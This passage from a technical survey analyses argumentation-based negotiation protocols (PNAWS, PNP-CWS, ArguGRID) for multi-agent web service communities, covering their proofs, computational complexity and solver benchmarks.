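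For the other moves, let o stand for the offer or statement that the agent has received, and o′ for a different offer:

| Reply | Condition in words | Condition in symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | The agent has an argument for o. | K ⊢ o |
| Challenge | It has no argument for o and none against it. | K ⊬ o and K ⊬ ¬o |
| Attack | It has an argument against o. | K ⊢ ¬o |
| Counter-offer | It has an argument for another offer. | K ⊢ o′ |
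| Refuse | None of the other replies is possible. | None of the above |

A consistent knowledge base supports o, supports ¬o or supports neither, so one of the conditions for accepting, challenging or attacking is always true. An agent has to make a counter-offer or refuse only when the ban on repetition rules out the reply that condition allows. Suppose the flight service's only argument against the lead service's terms is that other members get better ones. It can use this argument once. If the next offer is still too low, it has to find another argument, propose its own terms or refuse.

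Bentahar and Labban state this condition explicitly. In their protocol, an agent refuses an argument that it has already attacked, and if it can support another offer, it makes that offer at the same time. The other agent then treats the counter-offer like an opening offer. This also fixes the 2007 rule for refusals, because an agent refuses only after it has made its attack.

The separate move makes the record of a negotiation easier to read. An outside program could list every set of terms either side has proposed without interpreting the arguments in between. It could also compare the final deal with the earlier offers, which will matter in Bentahar and colleagues' example.

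### What an agent can accept

The acceptance rules let an agent accept only what it can already prove. This is a problem for the newcomer that turned down a good offer because it expected only ten jobs a month, when the lead service had records of 19 or 20.

Suppose the newcomer has no information about the number of jobs either way. The negotiation then runs as follows:

1. The lead service states that new members get at least 19 jobs a month.
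2. The newcomer has no argument for or against this, so it challenges the statement.
3. The lead service justifies it with last year's records.
4. The newcomer has no argument for or against the records, so it challenges them too.
5. The lead service can only repeat that the records are accurate.

The newcomer still cannot prove that the records are accurate, so it is not allowed to accept them. It also has no argument to attack them with, and it is not allowed to challenge them again. It can only make a counter-offer or refuse, even though the lead service has told the truth and given all its evidence.

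If the newcomer firmly believes that members get only ten jobs, it cannot accept the correction either. Its knowledge base is consistent, so the newcomer cannot use it to prove the opposite of a statement it contains. The newcomer will attack the records even if they are accurate.

Bentahar and Labban fill part of this gap with trust. When an agent can support a statement only with the statement itself, the listener accepts it if it considers the speaker trustworthy and otherwise refuses it. In one of their examples, two agents argue about whether newspapers may publish a piece of information. The first says they may, because the information is public. When the second asks why it is public, the first answers that it concerns a government minister, and that information about ministers is public. If the second keeps asking why, the first will eventually only be able to repeat its claim, and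 the second will have to decide whether to trust it.

The newcomer could accept the records if it trusted the community, but it needs a reason to trust a community it has never dealt with. It could instead ask existing members or clients about the number of jobs and add their answers to its knowledge base. This would have to happen outside the games, which describe a conversation between two agents.

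In the 2007 paper, an agent that believes p and is persuaded of ¬p deletes p and the arguments for it from its knowledge base and adds ¬p. Bentahar and colleagues cite this when they compare PNAWS with the thirteen requirements for dialogue protocols, and they conclude that PNAWS meets them all, including freedom to change one's mind. But under the published condition for acceptance, an agent can never reach the point of making this change, so either the program uses a further rule or the condition is wrong.

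Their claim that outsiders can verify an agent's compliance by checking whether it has an argument for or against a statement is also too strong. The check requires access to the agent's private knowledge base, which other firms will not normally have. If the newcomer can prove that an offer is fair but hopes for a better one, it can pretend to have no opinion and send a challenge. The lead service cannot distinguish this from an honest question.

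Without a way to take in new facts, the protocols work best as a search for terms that both agents can already support. The newcomer and the lead service may each have arguments for dozens of possible contracts. By trading offers and objections, they can find one they both have arguments for.

### A negotiation over two terms

Bentahar and colleagues illustrate PNP-CWS with a negotiation of this kind. Each offer has two figures, for participation in composite services and for an increase in availability. In the table, the lead service opens the negotiation, and the newcomer's goal is to maximize both figures.

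| Step | Move | Participation | Availability increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The lead service makes an offer. | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | The newcomer attacks it as below the community average. | | |
| 3 | The lead service makes a new offer. | 30 | 25 |
| 4 | The newcomer attacks again. | | |
| 5 | The lead service makes a third offer. | 25 | 35 |
| 6 | The newcomer makes a counter-offer. | 28 | 35 |
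| 7 | The lead service makes a fourth offer. | 27 | 32 |
| 8 | The newcomer accepts. | 27 | 32 |

According to Bentahar and colleagues, the negotiation leads to a better deal, which is true compared with the opening offer. The newcomer gets 27 instead of 20 for participation and 32 instead of 30 for availability, so it does better however it weighs the two terms.

The comparison with step 5 is less clear, because the final deal has two points more for participation and three fewer for availability. Suppose the newcomer rates every offer by the formula

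score = w × participation + (1 − w) × availability increase,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much weight it gives to participation. The final deal has a higher score than the offer at step 5 if

27w + 32(1 − w) > 25w + 35(1 − w),

which simplifies to 2w > 3(1 − w), or w > 0.6. A newcomer that cares equally about the two terms would have done better to accept at step 5.

The offer at step 3 sets a limit in the other direction. It had three points more for participation than the final deal and seven fewer for availability, so the final deal is better only if 7(1 − w) > 3w, or w < 0.7. The scores for three different newcomers show the pattern, with the best offer for each in bold:

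| Lead service's offer | w = 0.5 | w = 0.65 | w = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1: 20 and 30 | 25 | 23.5 | 22 |
| Step 3: 30 and 25 | 27.5 | 28.25 | **29** |
| Step 5: 25 and 35 | **30** | 28.5 | 27 |
| Step 7: 27 and 32 | 29.5 | **28.75** | 28 |

The final deal is therefore the best of the lead service's four offers only for a newcomer that gives participation between 0.6 and 0.7 of the weight. Any other newcomer rejected a better offer earlier. Rejecting it may have been reasonable at the time, because the next offer could have been better still. But a newcomer with equal weights should not accept at step 8. The ban on repetition prevents the lead service from making its third offer again, but the newcomer has never proposed those terms, so it can counter-offer 25 and 35 if it can support them.

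Both sides could also gain from the change between steps 5 and 7. A lead service with many requests to hand out may find participation cheap to provide and availability expensive. If participation makes up less than 0.6 of its costs, by a formula like the newcomer's, moving from 25 and 35 to 27 and 32 saves it money. If the newcomer's weight is above 0.6, each side gives up what it values less. Agents can find such exchanges through offers alone, as in the trade-off method of Jennings and colleagues.

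From the attack at step 2, the lead service learns that the newcomer is comparing the offer with what other members get, which it could not learn from a bare refusal. Its next offer raises participation by ten points but cuts availability by five, and the newcomer attacks again. If the lead service knows the community average, it could have offered at least the average on both terms. The example does not show whether the reason changed the lead service's behaviour, because there is no second run in which the newcomer refuses without giving a reason.

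PNP-CWS also leaves the choice of figures to the agents. The games determine when the lead service may make a new offer, but not whether that offer should be 30 and 25 or 27 and 32. Bentahar and colleagues deliberately separate the public protocol from private strategy, but most of the skill in the example lies in the strategy.

The figures fit awkwardly into the logic because the Horn clauses in these protocols are made of whole statements that are true or false, and they have no arithmetic. "27 and 32" has to be one statement and "28 and 35" another, and an agent cannot deduce from the clauses alone that 28 is more than 27. If both figures can be any whole number from 1 to 40, there are 1,600 possible offers, so an agent needs either a statement about each one or a separate program that does the arithmetic and adds the results to the knowledge base.

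The large number of offers also weakens the ban on repetition, which Bentahar and colleagues count as a protection against disruptive behaviour. An agent can waste time without breaking any rule by changing one figure by one point in each new offer, as long as it can support the offers.

### The two prototypes

Bentahar and colleagues built a prototype of PNAWS with JACK, a commercial platform for writing software agents in Java. JACK follows the belief-desire-intention model, which describes an agent by what it believes, what it wants to achieve and which goals it is currently committed to. JACK has outlasted the registries that the communities were supposed to search, and AOS Group's *Software Agent Platforms* still lists it, next to a newer platform that the company is developing.

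Each agent in the prototype keeps its knowledge base in tables, and JACK automatically maintains the consistency of the beliefs in them. The prototype stores an argument as a conclusion and a list of supporting clauses. The agents also share a table that defines every basic statement, so that "fast" means the same thing to a lead service and a newcomer.

A dialogue game consists of an event and a plan. When the lead service attacks a claim, for example, its agent creates an attack event and sends it as a message to the newcomer's agent, which looks for a plan that handles attacks. The plan searches the knowledge base for arguments, picks a legal reply and sends it back as another event, which the lead service's agent handles with its own plan. The programmers stored the games outside the agents, in a shared location, so a new service could join in without its own copy of the rules in its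 program.

Bentahar and colleagues give no measurements in their 2007 paper. They report only that the agents generated arguments and reached agreement faster when their knowledge bases were small, and that a lead service and a newcomer agreed faster when the newcomer had few communities to choose from. Both results are expected, since a smaller knowledge base takes less time to search and fewer communities mean fewer offers to consider.

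PNP-CWS uses Jadex, a free platform from the University of Hamburg. Pokahr, Braubach and Lamersdorf explain in *Jadex* that they wanted both ordinary software developers and specialists in artificial intelligence to be able to use the platform. A developer lists an agent's beliefs, goals and plans in an XML file and writes the steps of each plan in Java.

Jadex differs from most earlier platforms of its type in how it treats goals. Older systems usually handled a goal as just another event that sets off a plan. In Jadex, a goal is a separate object that an agent can adopt, pursue, suspend and drop, and an agent may hold goals that conflict with each other. Pokahr and colleagues distinguish four types, which would suit a web service in a community as follows:

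| Type of goal | What the agent does | Possible use in a community |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perform | Carries out certain actions, whatever their result | Answer every invitation |
| Achieve | Tries different plans until it reaches a certain state | Join a community |
| Query | Finds a piece of information | Find out how much work members get |
| Maintain | Acts whenever a certain state no longer holds | Keep at least ten jobs a month |

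A service with the last of these goals could reopen negotiations by itself when its work fell below the guaranteed rate. However, Jadex lets an agent store any Java object as a belief, not just logical statements, so developers who want agents to reason with Horn clauses have to add that support themselves.

Bentahar and colleagues timed the second prototype. The time rose from 2 seconds with 5 web services to 7 seconds with 30, and from 4 seconds with 50 propositions in the agents' knowledge bases to 8 seconds with 100. In both tests the time grew no faster than the number of services or propositions, but these numbers are small. Combining ten possible values of participation with ten of availability would fill a knowledge base of 100 propositions.

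How much a delay of several seconds matters depends on what the agents are negotiating. A membership contract may run for six months, so a service can easily spend eight seconds negotiating it. But Bentahar and colleagues also want members to argue over who takes part in a composite service while the client waits. In the trip with a 25-second limit, a seven-second argument would leave 18 seconds for the bookings. Flight service B takes 20 seconds to confirm, so it would run out of time before the argument ended. Bentahar and Labban avoid the issue by assuming that agents have unlimited time to negotiate.

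The timings also lack a baseline, because Bentahar and colleagues did not run the same services with agents that trade offers without giving reasons, or with agents that accept and refuse by a fixed rule. The prototypes show that a computer can carry out the protocol in a few seconds, but not whether the protocol leads more services to join a community, divides the work more fairly, or gets anyone a better contract.

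## What has been proved about the community protocol, and on what assumptions

The prototypes do not show that the protocols lead to better contracts, but their designers also offer mathematical proofs. In 2007 Bentahar and colleagues proved that a PNAWS conversation always ends and that an agent can work out its replies quickly. Their 2008 paper adds two theorems about PNP-CWS: both agents can support any deal they accept (soundness), and they will find such a deal if one exists (completeness). Termination and soundness hold, with small reservations, but completeness fails under the published rules. The speed results are correct but cover only agents whose own knowledge contains no conflicts.

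### Termination

The proof that the protocol terminates assumes that agents may not repeat a move. Each message has a finite length and each knowledge base is finite, so the agents eventually run out of moves.

The proof also needs the assumption that the number of possible messages is finite, which does not follow from each message having finite length. The prototype meets this assumption because its agents share a fixed table of basic statements, from which they can build only finitely many different clauses.

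The limit can still be very large, because the 2007 definitions allow an argument to contain premises it doesn't need. Suppose a consistent knowledge base holds 50 statements, and two of them, "fast" and "fast → admit", prove that the community should admit the applicant. The agent can add any selection of the other 48 without changing the conclusion. That gives 2⁴⁸ versions of the argument, about 281 trillion, whereas there would be only one if supports had to be minimal. Each version counts as new under the ban on repetition.

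Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, prove a much tighter limit for their own persuasion protocol, in which the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the size of the larger knowledge base. They get this limit by making the protocol rigid. If the listener has a stronger counterargument, the dialogue ends before the speaker can question the grounds for it, which they call "rather unnatural". PNAWS lets the speaker respond to the counterargument, so the tight limit does not hold for it.

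Bentahar and colleagues also conclude that every PNAWS conversation ends in acceptance or refusal, which does not follow. For example, the newcomer that could neither accept nor attack the lead service's records had already challenged them. The PNAWS grammar allows a refusal at this point, but only the entry and attack games contain a rule for refusing, so the conversation stops without either outcome. PNP-CWS fixes this by letting an agent refuse when it has no other reply.

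### Soundness

The soundness theorem follows almost directly from the rules of PNP-CWS. An agent may offer only terms for which it has an argument, and the other agent may accept them only if it has one too.

The theorem therefore assumes that the agents obey rules about their private knowledge. A service that urgently needs work could accept terms it has no argument for, and its message would look the same as if it had one. The theorem also requires little of a deal. In the 2008 example, the newcomer could support the final terms but may already have turned down better ones.

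### Completeness

The 2008 paper defines an agreement as an offer that each agent can support from its own knowledge base. Its completeness proof, however, moves to the union of the two knowledge bases, which is a different thing. Let o be the offer and p the statement that new members get at least 19 jobs a month:

| Lead service knows | Newcomer knows | Does the union support o? | Does each agent support o? |
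| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p, p → o | p, p → o | Yes | Yes |
| p | p → o | Yes | No |
| o | ¬o | Yes | No |

In the last row the union contains an argument for the offer, but the newcomer would attack it. The middle row matters more because giving reasons should help in such cases. The lead service has the fact, and the newcomer has the rule that makes the fact decisive. Neither can prove o alone, so neither can propose it. The lead service can state p, but the newcomer may not accept a statement it cannot already prove.

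Parsons and colleagues avoid this by letting each agent reason from its own knowledge base together with everything the other agent has publicly asserted. Once the lead service has stated p, the newcomer can derive o. Whether it then accepts depends on its attitude. A credulous agent accepts any statement for which it now has an argument. A cautious agent does so only if it has no stronger argument against the statement. A sceptical agent instead requires its argument to survive every attack, either by its own strength or because other arguments defeat the attacker. So it may accept a statement despite a stronger argument against it, if a still stronger one defeats that argument.

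Pooling knowledge does not guarantee success either. In 2002, Parsons and colleagues gave a counterexample for a protocol in which two agents look for a proof together. In a community version of it, the newcomer knows two rules, that joining is worthwhile if the reward is large and that joining is worthwhile if there is plenty of work. The lead service knows that there is plenty of work. If the newcomer states the reward rule first, the lead service has nothing to add and the inquiry fails. The agents would have found the proof if the newcomer had stated both rules, or if the protocol had let them go back and try the other one. Parsons and colleagues present this as a limitation of their protocol. The 2008 paper claims completeness without ruling out such failures.

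Even if completeness means only that the agents will reach a deal if each can support one from its own knowledge, the theorem has to assume that they get past the opening invitation. A flight service whose past dealings with other communities went badly may refuse the invitation, which ends the negotiation before the service receives any terms.

Even then, the two agents can fail to reach the deal while making only legal moves. Suppose both agents can support o, only the newcomer can support a, and only the lead service can support b and c.

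| Step | Move | Could the agent have accepted instead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The lead service offers o. | |
| 2 | The newcomer counter-offers a. | Yes |
| 3 | The lead service counter-offers b. | No |
| 4 | The newcomer counter-offers o. | No |
| 5 | The lead service counter-offers c. | Yes |

The newcomer cannot support c and has no new terms to propose. The agents can exchange challenges and attacks until these run out, but both have already offered o and may not offer it again. The talks end in a refusal, although no agent has lied and none has refused while another move was open.

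The theorem fails because an agent may make a counter-offer when it could accept. It would hold under a stricter rule that an agent must accept any offer it can support. Before refusing, an agent would have to propose every set of terms it can support, including o, and the other agent would then have to accept o unless they had already agreed on something else. Even with only two terms to settle, this could take more than a thousand offers from each side.

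But under the stricter rule, agents cannot hold out for better terms, so a newcomer would have to take the lead service's opening offer if it was acceptable at all. The repaired theorem also still requires that agents refuse only when they have no other move. A service that hopes for a better invitation later has good reason to refuse before then, and because its knowledge base is private, the lead service cannot tell whether it had other moves left. Completeness is a reasonable requirement for two agents searching together for acceptable terms, but it is much harder to achieve when they are bargaining.

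### How hard it is to find an argument

A program solves a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as the square. The class NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for all of them, but nobody knows such a method. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true.

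In full propositional logic, finding an argument is harder still. The program has to choose a consistent support and then show that the conclusion holds in every case in which the support is true, and there may be exponentially many cases. Parsons and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Their proof translates questions such as this one into argumentation:

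Is there a value of x such that, for every value of y, (x or y) and (x or not y) is true?

The answer is yes, because x can be true. In the translation, the knowledge base contains both "x is true" and "x is false". A consistent support can use only one of them, so choosing a support means choosing a value for x. The conclusion is the formula itself, which must then hold for every value of y.

Parsons and colleagues trace the difficulty to the computation needed for proofs in propositional logic and name Horn clauses as a language in which proof is fast. Bentahar and colleagues use Horn clauses, so a program can start from the known facts, apply every rule whose conditions are met, add the results to the facts and repeat until nothing new appears. If the knowledge base is consistent, the program need not search for a support. There is an argument if the whole knowledge base proves the conclusion,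 and otherwise there is none, because no part of it could prove the conclusion either.

This always works for definite clauses, which have exactly one part without a "not", such as "fast" or "fast → admit". They cannot contradict each other, because they are all true if every basic statement is true.

An inconsistent knowledge base cannot serve as a support, so the program has to decide what to leave out. Bentahar and colleagues prove that finding an argument is then NP-complete, by translating satisfiability into a set of Horn clauses. The result is right, but the proof has a hole. Take the two clauses "x" and "not x", which cannot both be true. With x′ standing for "not x", the translation is

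{x, x′, ¬x ∨ ¬x′, x → y₁, x′ → y₂},

and the program looks for an argument that both y₁ and y₂ hold. The third statement should stop it from using x and x′ together. But a support may omit any statement, and the other four are consistent and prove the conclusion, so the translation reports a solution where none exists.

The remedy is to add ¬x ∨ ¬x′ to the conclusion, so that the support has to include it. Creignou and colleagues use a conclusion of this kind in one of their proofs and independently confirm that the problem is NP-complete for Horn clauses.

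The failed translation also points to an easy case, in which each entry in the knowledge base is a single Horn clause and the conclusion contains no "not". Clauses with only negated parts never help to prove such a conclusion, so the program can discard them. The remaining clauses are definite and therefore consistent, so a lead service with contradictory records can still find an argument for "admit" quickly. This shortcut fails when the conclusion is a negation, which is what an attack usually needs.

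The table compares the computational complexity of three tasks. DP is the class of problems that ask whether the answer to one NP question is yes and the answer to another is no. It lies below Σ₂ᵖ.

| Task | Full propositional logic | Horn, inconsistent | Horn, consistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find out whether a conclusion has an argument | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Check a given argument, including that its support is minimal | DP-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial |
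| Find out whether anything attacks a given argument | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | In NP | Polynomial |

*Parameterized Complexity of Logic-Based Argumentation in Schaefer's Framework* (Mahmood, 2021) extends the analysis to how computational complexity depends on particular features of the input as well as on the type of clause.

### The price of fast reasoning

Reasoning with definite clauses is fast because they rule nothing out. They are all true when every basic statement is true, so they cannot prove any basic statement false. An agent that knows only definite clauses can argue for admitting a service, but it cannot attack an argument because it cannot prove "not fast" or "not admit". To attack, it needs a clause such as "the service is never both late and fast". Bentahar and colleagues therefore use general Horn clauses for attacks, so their speed results for attacks depend on the knowledge base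 being consistent.

A consistent agent cannot have arguments both for and against the same statement, so attacks occur only between arguments from different agents. Within a single agent's knowledge, Dung's rules for choosing between arguments are not needed.

Suppose the lead service has a log showing that a flight service is always on time and a client's complaint that it is always late. The lead service has to drop one of these records before it can use the protocol. It can do this quickly by going through its statements in order and keeping each one that does not contradict those already kept. But then the order of the list determines which record is kept, and argumentation was supposed to settle such conflicts. The agents of Parsons and colleagues can start with both records, ranked by how strongly they believe them, and weigh the resulting arguments, but this takes more computation.

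### Minimal supports

The 2008 paper requires supports to be minimal, a condition the 2007 paper had rejected as too much work. But it keeps a lemma that holds only without this requirement: if a support proves a conclusion, then adding more statements from a definite knowledge base gives another argument for the same conclusion. For example, adding "cheap" to {fast, fast → admit} gives a set that still proves "admit", but this set is not an argument because "cheap" is not needed for the proof.

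The result that the lemma was meant to prove survives. As Creignou and colleagues point out, a minimal support exists exactly when some support exists. An agent can test whether its whole consistent knowledge base proves the conclusion and, if it does, trim it one statement at a time. From

{fast, cheap, fast → admit, cheap → admit}

it can remove "fast", because "admit" still follows from the other reason. It then has to keep "cheap", can remove "fast → admit", and has to keep "cheap → admit". For n statements this takes n fast tests.

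Checking minimality is easier than Bentahar and colleagues feared in 2007, even in full propositional logic. They cite the 2003 results, in which checking minimality is as hard as the complement of a Σ₂ᵖ problem, but the proof starts from an inconsistent set of statements. When the support is known to be consistent, the premise-by-premise test is enough, so checking a complete argument is only DP-complete.

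### What current solvers can do

Worst-case results are a poor guide to how long an ordinary dispute would take. The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) tests programs on actual problems. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, by Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, describes a set of 322 abstract frameworks for the 2025 round, each with at least 100 arguments. Another 320 problems use assumption-based argumentation, in which only marked statements can be attacked. Solvers had 1,200 seconds per problem, and a failure counted as 2,400 seconds.

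| Task | Best solver | Average score in seconds | Share of failures, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract: is the argument in some preferred extension? | mu-toksia | 88 | 3.7% |
| Abstract: is it in all of them? | mu-toksia | 127 | 5.3% |
| Abstract: find one preferred extension | Fudge | 98 | 4.1% |
| Assumption-based: is the statement in some preferred extension? | ASPforABA | 294 | 12.2% |
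| Assumption-based: is it in all of them? | ASPforABA | 344 | 14.3% |
| Assumption-based: find one preferred extension | ASPforABA | 190 | 7.9% |

The last column follows from the scoring, since failures on 4% of the problems would by themselves add 96 seconds to the average. The competition no longer tests grounded extensions, which a program can compute in polynomial time.

These problems are much larger than a typical membership dispute. The negotiations that Cheng and colleagues recorded averaged only about 20 arguments. Some of the assumption-based problems were also designed to be hard, whereas a set inspired by a real application was computationally simple for the tasks in the competition. Bentahar and colleagues used satisfiability to show that argumentation can be hard. Several of the solvers make argumentation manageable in practice by translating it into satisfiability and passing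 it to a specialised program.

A separate track is closer to a dialogue because the framework changes between questions. Only two solvers entered, and their answers differed on one problem that involved all preferred extensions. The score for one of them, Scallop, on that task rose from 230 seconds in the first presentation to 2,349 in ICCMA's *Results and Data*. *ICCMA 2025* (Wallner, 2026) describes the final results as slightly updated. A community that recomputed the accepted arguments after every move would be relying on the least tested part of the field.

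Before using a solver for abstract frameworks, an agent would also have to build a complete list of arguments and attacks. If arguments may include premises they don't use, a knowledge base of 50 statements could yield trillions of entries. Assumption-based solvers take the rules as input instead. Those rules resemble definite clauses, and a separate list records which statement counts against which assumption, for example "late" against "fast". Agents can then object to each other without rules that prove negations.

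### PNAWS and the thirteen requirements

Bentahar and colleagues score PNAWS against the thirteen requirements for dialogue protocols and find that it meets all of them, usually with a sentence of explanation for each. Six of these judgements are fair. The protocol has a stated purpose, leaves agents their own aims, excludes nobody, publishes its rules, applies the same ones to every member and has only seven moves. The other seven are doubtful:

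| Requirement | Reason given | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit theory of argument | The specification includes one. | It does not settle which arguments an agent should finally accept. |
| Rules that refer only to observable messages | The specification separates actions from their logical meaning. | The conditions for replies depend on private knowledge. |
| No deadlocks or endless cycles | The protocol provably ends. | An agent can be left without a legal reply. |
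| Moves that help to resolve the dialogue | The rules do not prevent a normal ending. | Not preventing an ending is less than helping to reach one. |
| Limits on disruption | Agents may not repeat moves or arguments. | An agent can pad an old argument with idle premises. |
| Freedom to change one's mind | Agents can accept arguments and update their knowledge. | There is no move for withdrawing a commitment. |
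| Little computation | Reasoning takes polynomial time. | This covers each reply of a consistent agent, not the number of replies. |

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Requiring minimal supports would stop the padding, the refusal rule of PNP-CWS removes the deadlock, and a designer could add a move for withdrawing. The dependence on private knowledge is harder to fix. If the rules referred only to messages, outsiders could check them. But an agent could then accept an offer without having an argument for it, and the soundness theorem would no longer hold.

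## Choosing and contracting services by weighing assumptions

A lead service that holds both a punctuality log and a complaint contradicting it has to discard one before it can use the community protocol. ArguGRID, a European research project that ran from 2006 to 2009, designed agents that can keep both records and argue about which to rely on. Francesca Toni, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, coordinated it. The project worked on the grid, a type of network in which organisations share computers, data and programs. According to CORDIS, the EU's record of research projects, the aim was for agents acting for buyers and providers to decide which services met a user's demands and to combine them into larger services.

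### Rules, assumptions and contraries

The agents reason by assumption-based argumentation. Toni, in *Assumption-based argumentation for selection and composition of services*, builds it from three parts:

- A **rule** has the form "if p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ, then c". A rule with no conditions is a fact.
- An **assumption** is a statement that an agent may use without proof but that others may challenge. No rule has an assumption as its conclusion.
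- The **contrary** of an assumption is the statement that counts against it.

To build an argument, an agent starts from the conclusion and works backwards through the rules until only assumptions are left. A set of assumptions X attacks a set Y if some part of X proves the contrary of a member of Y. An opponent can therefore challenge a conclusion only by attacking an assumption that supports it, and nobody can attack an argument that uses only facts and rules.

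The contrary of an assumption need not be its logical negation. In a later review, *Argumentative agents*, Toni suggests that the contrary of "this provider is reliable" might be "there is evidence against this provider". Attacks can then run in one direction only, which the Horn-clause definitions of Bentahar and colleagues did not achieve.

In the dispute over the flight-booking service, let "the service is fast" be an assumption whose contrary is "the service caused delays". The complaint's proof of this contrary depends on the assumption that the network worked, which a record of a network fault defeats. The argument for admission does not attack the complaint, because "the service is fast" is not the contrary of anything. The record of the fault therefore restores the argument for admission even under grounded semantics.

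An agent can also dispute whether a reason is good enough if the designer has added an assumption to the rule. For example, the designer can change "If the service is fast, admit it" to "If the service is fast and the community has room, admit it", and an opponent can then attack the assumption that the community has room. However, the designer has to foresee such disputes, because agents cannot challenge anything that the designer has not marked as an assumption.

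### A buyer and two suppliers

*Argumentative KGP agents for service composition* (Toni, 2008) gives the example of a software firm, Kappa, that promises a fixed price for three years, although another source reports that it has broken such promises before. The same problem arises with delivery dates. Suppose a buyer needs ordering software by 1 June. Kappa asks $20,000 and a rival, Delta, asks $30,000. Both promise to deliver on time, but a former client complains that Kappa was late. The buyer's first goal is on-time delivery, and its second is a price below $25,000.

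The agent treats its possible decisions as assumptions too. Each is the contrary of the other, so the agent cannot choose both.

| Assumption | Contrary |
| --- | --- |
| Buy from Kappa | Buy from Delta |
| Buy from Delta | Buy from Kappa |
| Kappa will be punctual | Kappa has a record of lateness |
| Delta will be punctual | Delta has a record of lateness |
| The complaint is reliable | The complainant is a competitor |

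It has four rules:

buy from Kappa → low price

buy from Kappa, Kappa will be punctual → on time

buy from Delta, Delta will be punctual → on time

the complaint is reliable → Kappa has a record of lateness

The agent first looks for an admissible set of assumptions that achieves both goals. Any such set must contain "buy from Kappa" and "Kappa will be punctual". "Buy from Delta" attacks the first assumption, but the set attacks back, since each decision is the contrary of the other. "The complaint is reliable" attacks the second because it can be used to prove that Kappa has a record of lateness. To counter this attack, the agent would have to prove that the complainant is a competitor, and it has no rule or fact that does so. No set that achieves both goals is therefore admissible, and the buyer cannot count on achieving both.

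The agent then drops the less important goal. The set {buy from Delta, Delta will be punctual} has only one attacker, "buy from Kappa", and attacks it in return. It is admissible and achieves on-time delivery. The set {buy from Kappa} is also admissible but achieves only the low price. The argumentation shows only what the buyer can count on from each supplier. The agent chooses Delta because the buyer ranked on-time delivery above a low price.

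New evidence can change this:

| Evidence about the complaint | Kappa's defended benefits | Delta's defended benefits | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody disputes it | Low price | On time | Delta |
| Kappa proves that the complainant is a competitor | Low price, on time | On time | Kappa |
| Kappa denies it, and nothing settles the matter | Low price | On time | Delta |

In the last case, the complaint and the denial attack each other, so the agent buys from Kappa in two preferred extensions, one where Kappa is punctual and one where it is late. In *Towards argumentation-based contract negotiation*, Dung, Thang and Toni (2008) credit an item only with the goals it achieves in every preferred extension. They prove that this ranks items the same way as comparing their worst cases.

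This method is very cautious. Kappa loses credit for punctuality over a single unresolved complaint, whether the chance of a late delivery is 1% or 60%. The ranking is also rigid, because meeting any number of less important goals can't make up for missing a more important one. If Delta asked $300,000, the agent would still choose it in the first and third cases, unless the buyer had ranked a price limit above punctuality.

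### From a requirement to a contract

In an ordinary workflow system, people decide which services to use and in what order. Azam, Curcin and colleagues, in *Towards Automatic Service Composition within ARGUGRID*, describe how the project passed these decisions to an agent. Morge, McGinnis and colleagues, in *Toward a Modular Architecture of Argumentative Agents to Compose Services*, divide the agent's work between three modules, one for deciding what kinds of service it needs, one for choosing particular services and providers, and one for conducting the exchange with them. With Toni's example of a firm that wants an electronic ordering system, the process runs as follows:

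1. **Requirements.** The firm states its goal, lower purchasing costs, along with its preferences and limits.
2. **Candidate services.** The first module draws up an abstract workflow, a plan that lists kinds of service without naming providers. Here it needs a computer program and an internet connection. The agent then searches for providers of each.
3. **Internal decision.** The second module weighs the particular services and providers against the firm's goals.
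4. **Exchange with the providers.** The third module sends and receives messages according to a protocol, while the second judges the offers.
5. **Executable workflow.** The agent returns a plan with names and terms, for example the program from a provider called ABC for 30,000 and the connection from Wind for 20,000. If the firm accepts the plan, the workflow system runs it. Otherwise the firm can reject the plan or change its requirements.

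Each provider's contract is the part of the final workflow that concerns it. ABC has to supply the program for 30,000, and Wind has a separate contract for the connection.

The MARGO engine makes the decisions in the first two modules. It attaches priorities to the agent's knowledge, goals and possible actions, and it can explain its choice to the user. It can also relax a requirement. In Morge and colleagues' holiday-booking example, MARGO first looks for a cheap trip to an attractive destination with good service. If it finds none, it drops the service requirement. MARGO uses a more general program, CaSAPI, to build and compare the arguments.

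The agents run on GOLEM, a platform that lets them exchange messages and represents web services as objects they can inspect and use. They search for services with certain properties through PLATON, a separate peer-to-peer network whose computers answer the search jointly. PLATON replaces the central registry, so the design does not depend on a public directory like the one that closed in 2006.

In the holiday example, the agent invites three providers to bid for the flight under the contract-net protocol. One refuses and two make offers, and the agent accepts the better offer. It then tries to book a youth hostel in Paris, but the hostel is full. The second module reports the failure to the first, which changes the plan to allow any cheap hostel, and the search succeeds.

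The agent in this example argues only internally, and the messages between agents are ordinary calls, bids and refusals that contain no reasons. The same is true of the contract negotiations in Dung, Thang and Toni's model. A house buyer uses argumentation to choose a property with enough rooms and safe foundations, then bargains with the seller over the price and completion date by offers alone. Each side makes the smallest possible concession whenever the other has conceded. Dung and colleagues prove that neither side can do better by departing from this strategy if the other follows it. But they assume that both sides are honest and know each other's preferences, an assumption that also limits many game-theoretic models.

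Toni's 2008 design lets agents exchange reasons. An agent can ask why another made or refused a request, and the other can reply with "because" and an argument. Suppose several providers make a joint offer and the buyer refuses because it distrusts one of them. If the buyer gives this reason, the others can replace that provider. Without a reason, they might give up even though a deal was possible. Toni describes this as ongoing work that still needed suitable protocols for persuasion.

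*Argumentative Agents for Service-Oriented Computing* (Morge, McGinnis and colleagues, 2013) works through a negotiation in more detail. An agent called Al sells computer systems and needs an internet connection from another agent, Bob, to complete its offer to a buyer. Before negotiating, a purchasing agent looks for suppliers, gathers information, draws up a shortlist, asks for quotes and picks one supplier. If the negotiation fails, it picks another, and if no supplier is suitable, it asks its user to relax the requirements.

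| | Al's preference | Bob's preference | Contract |
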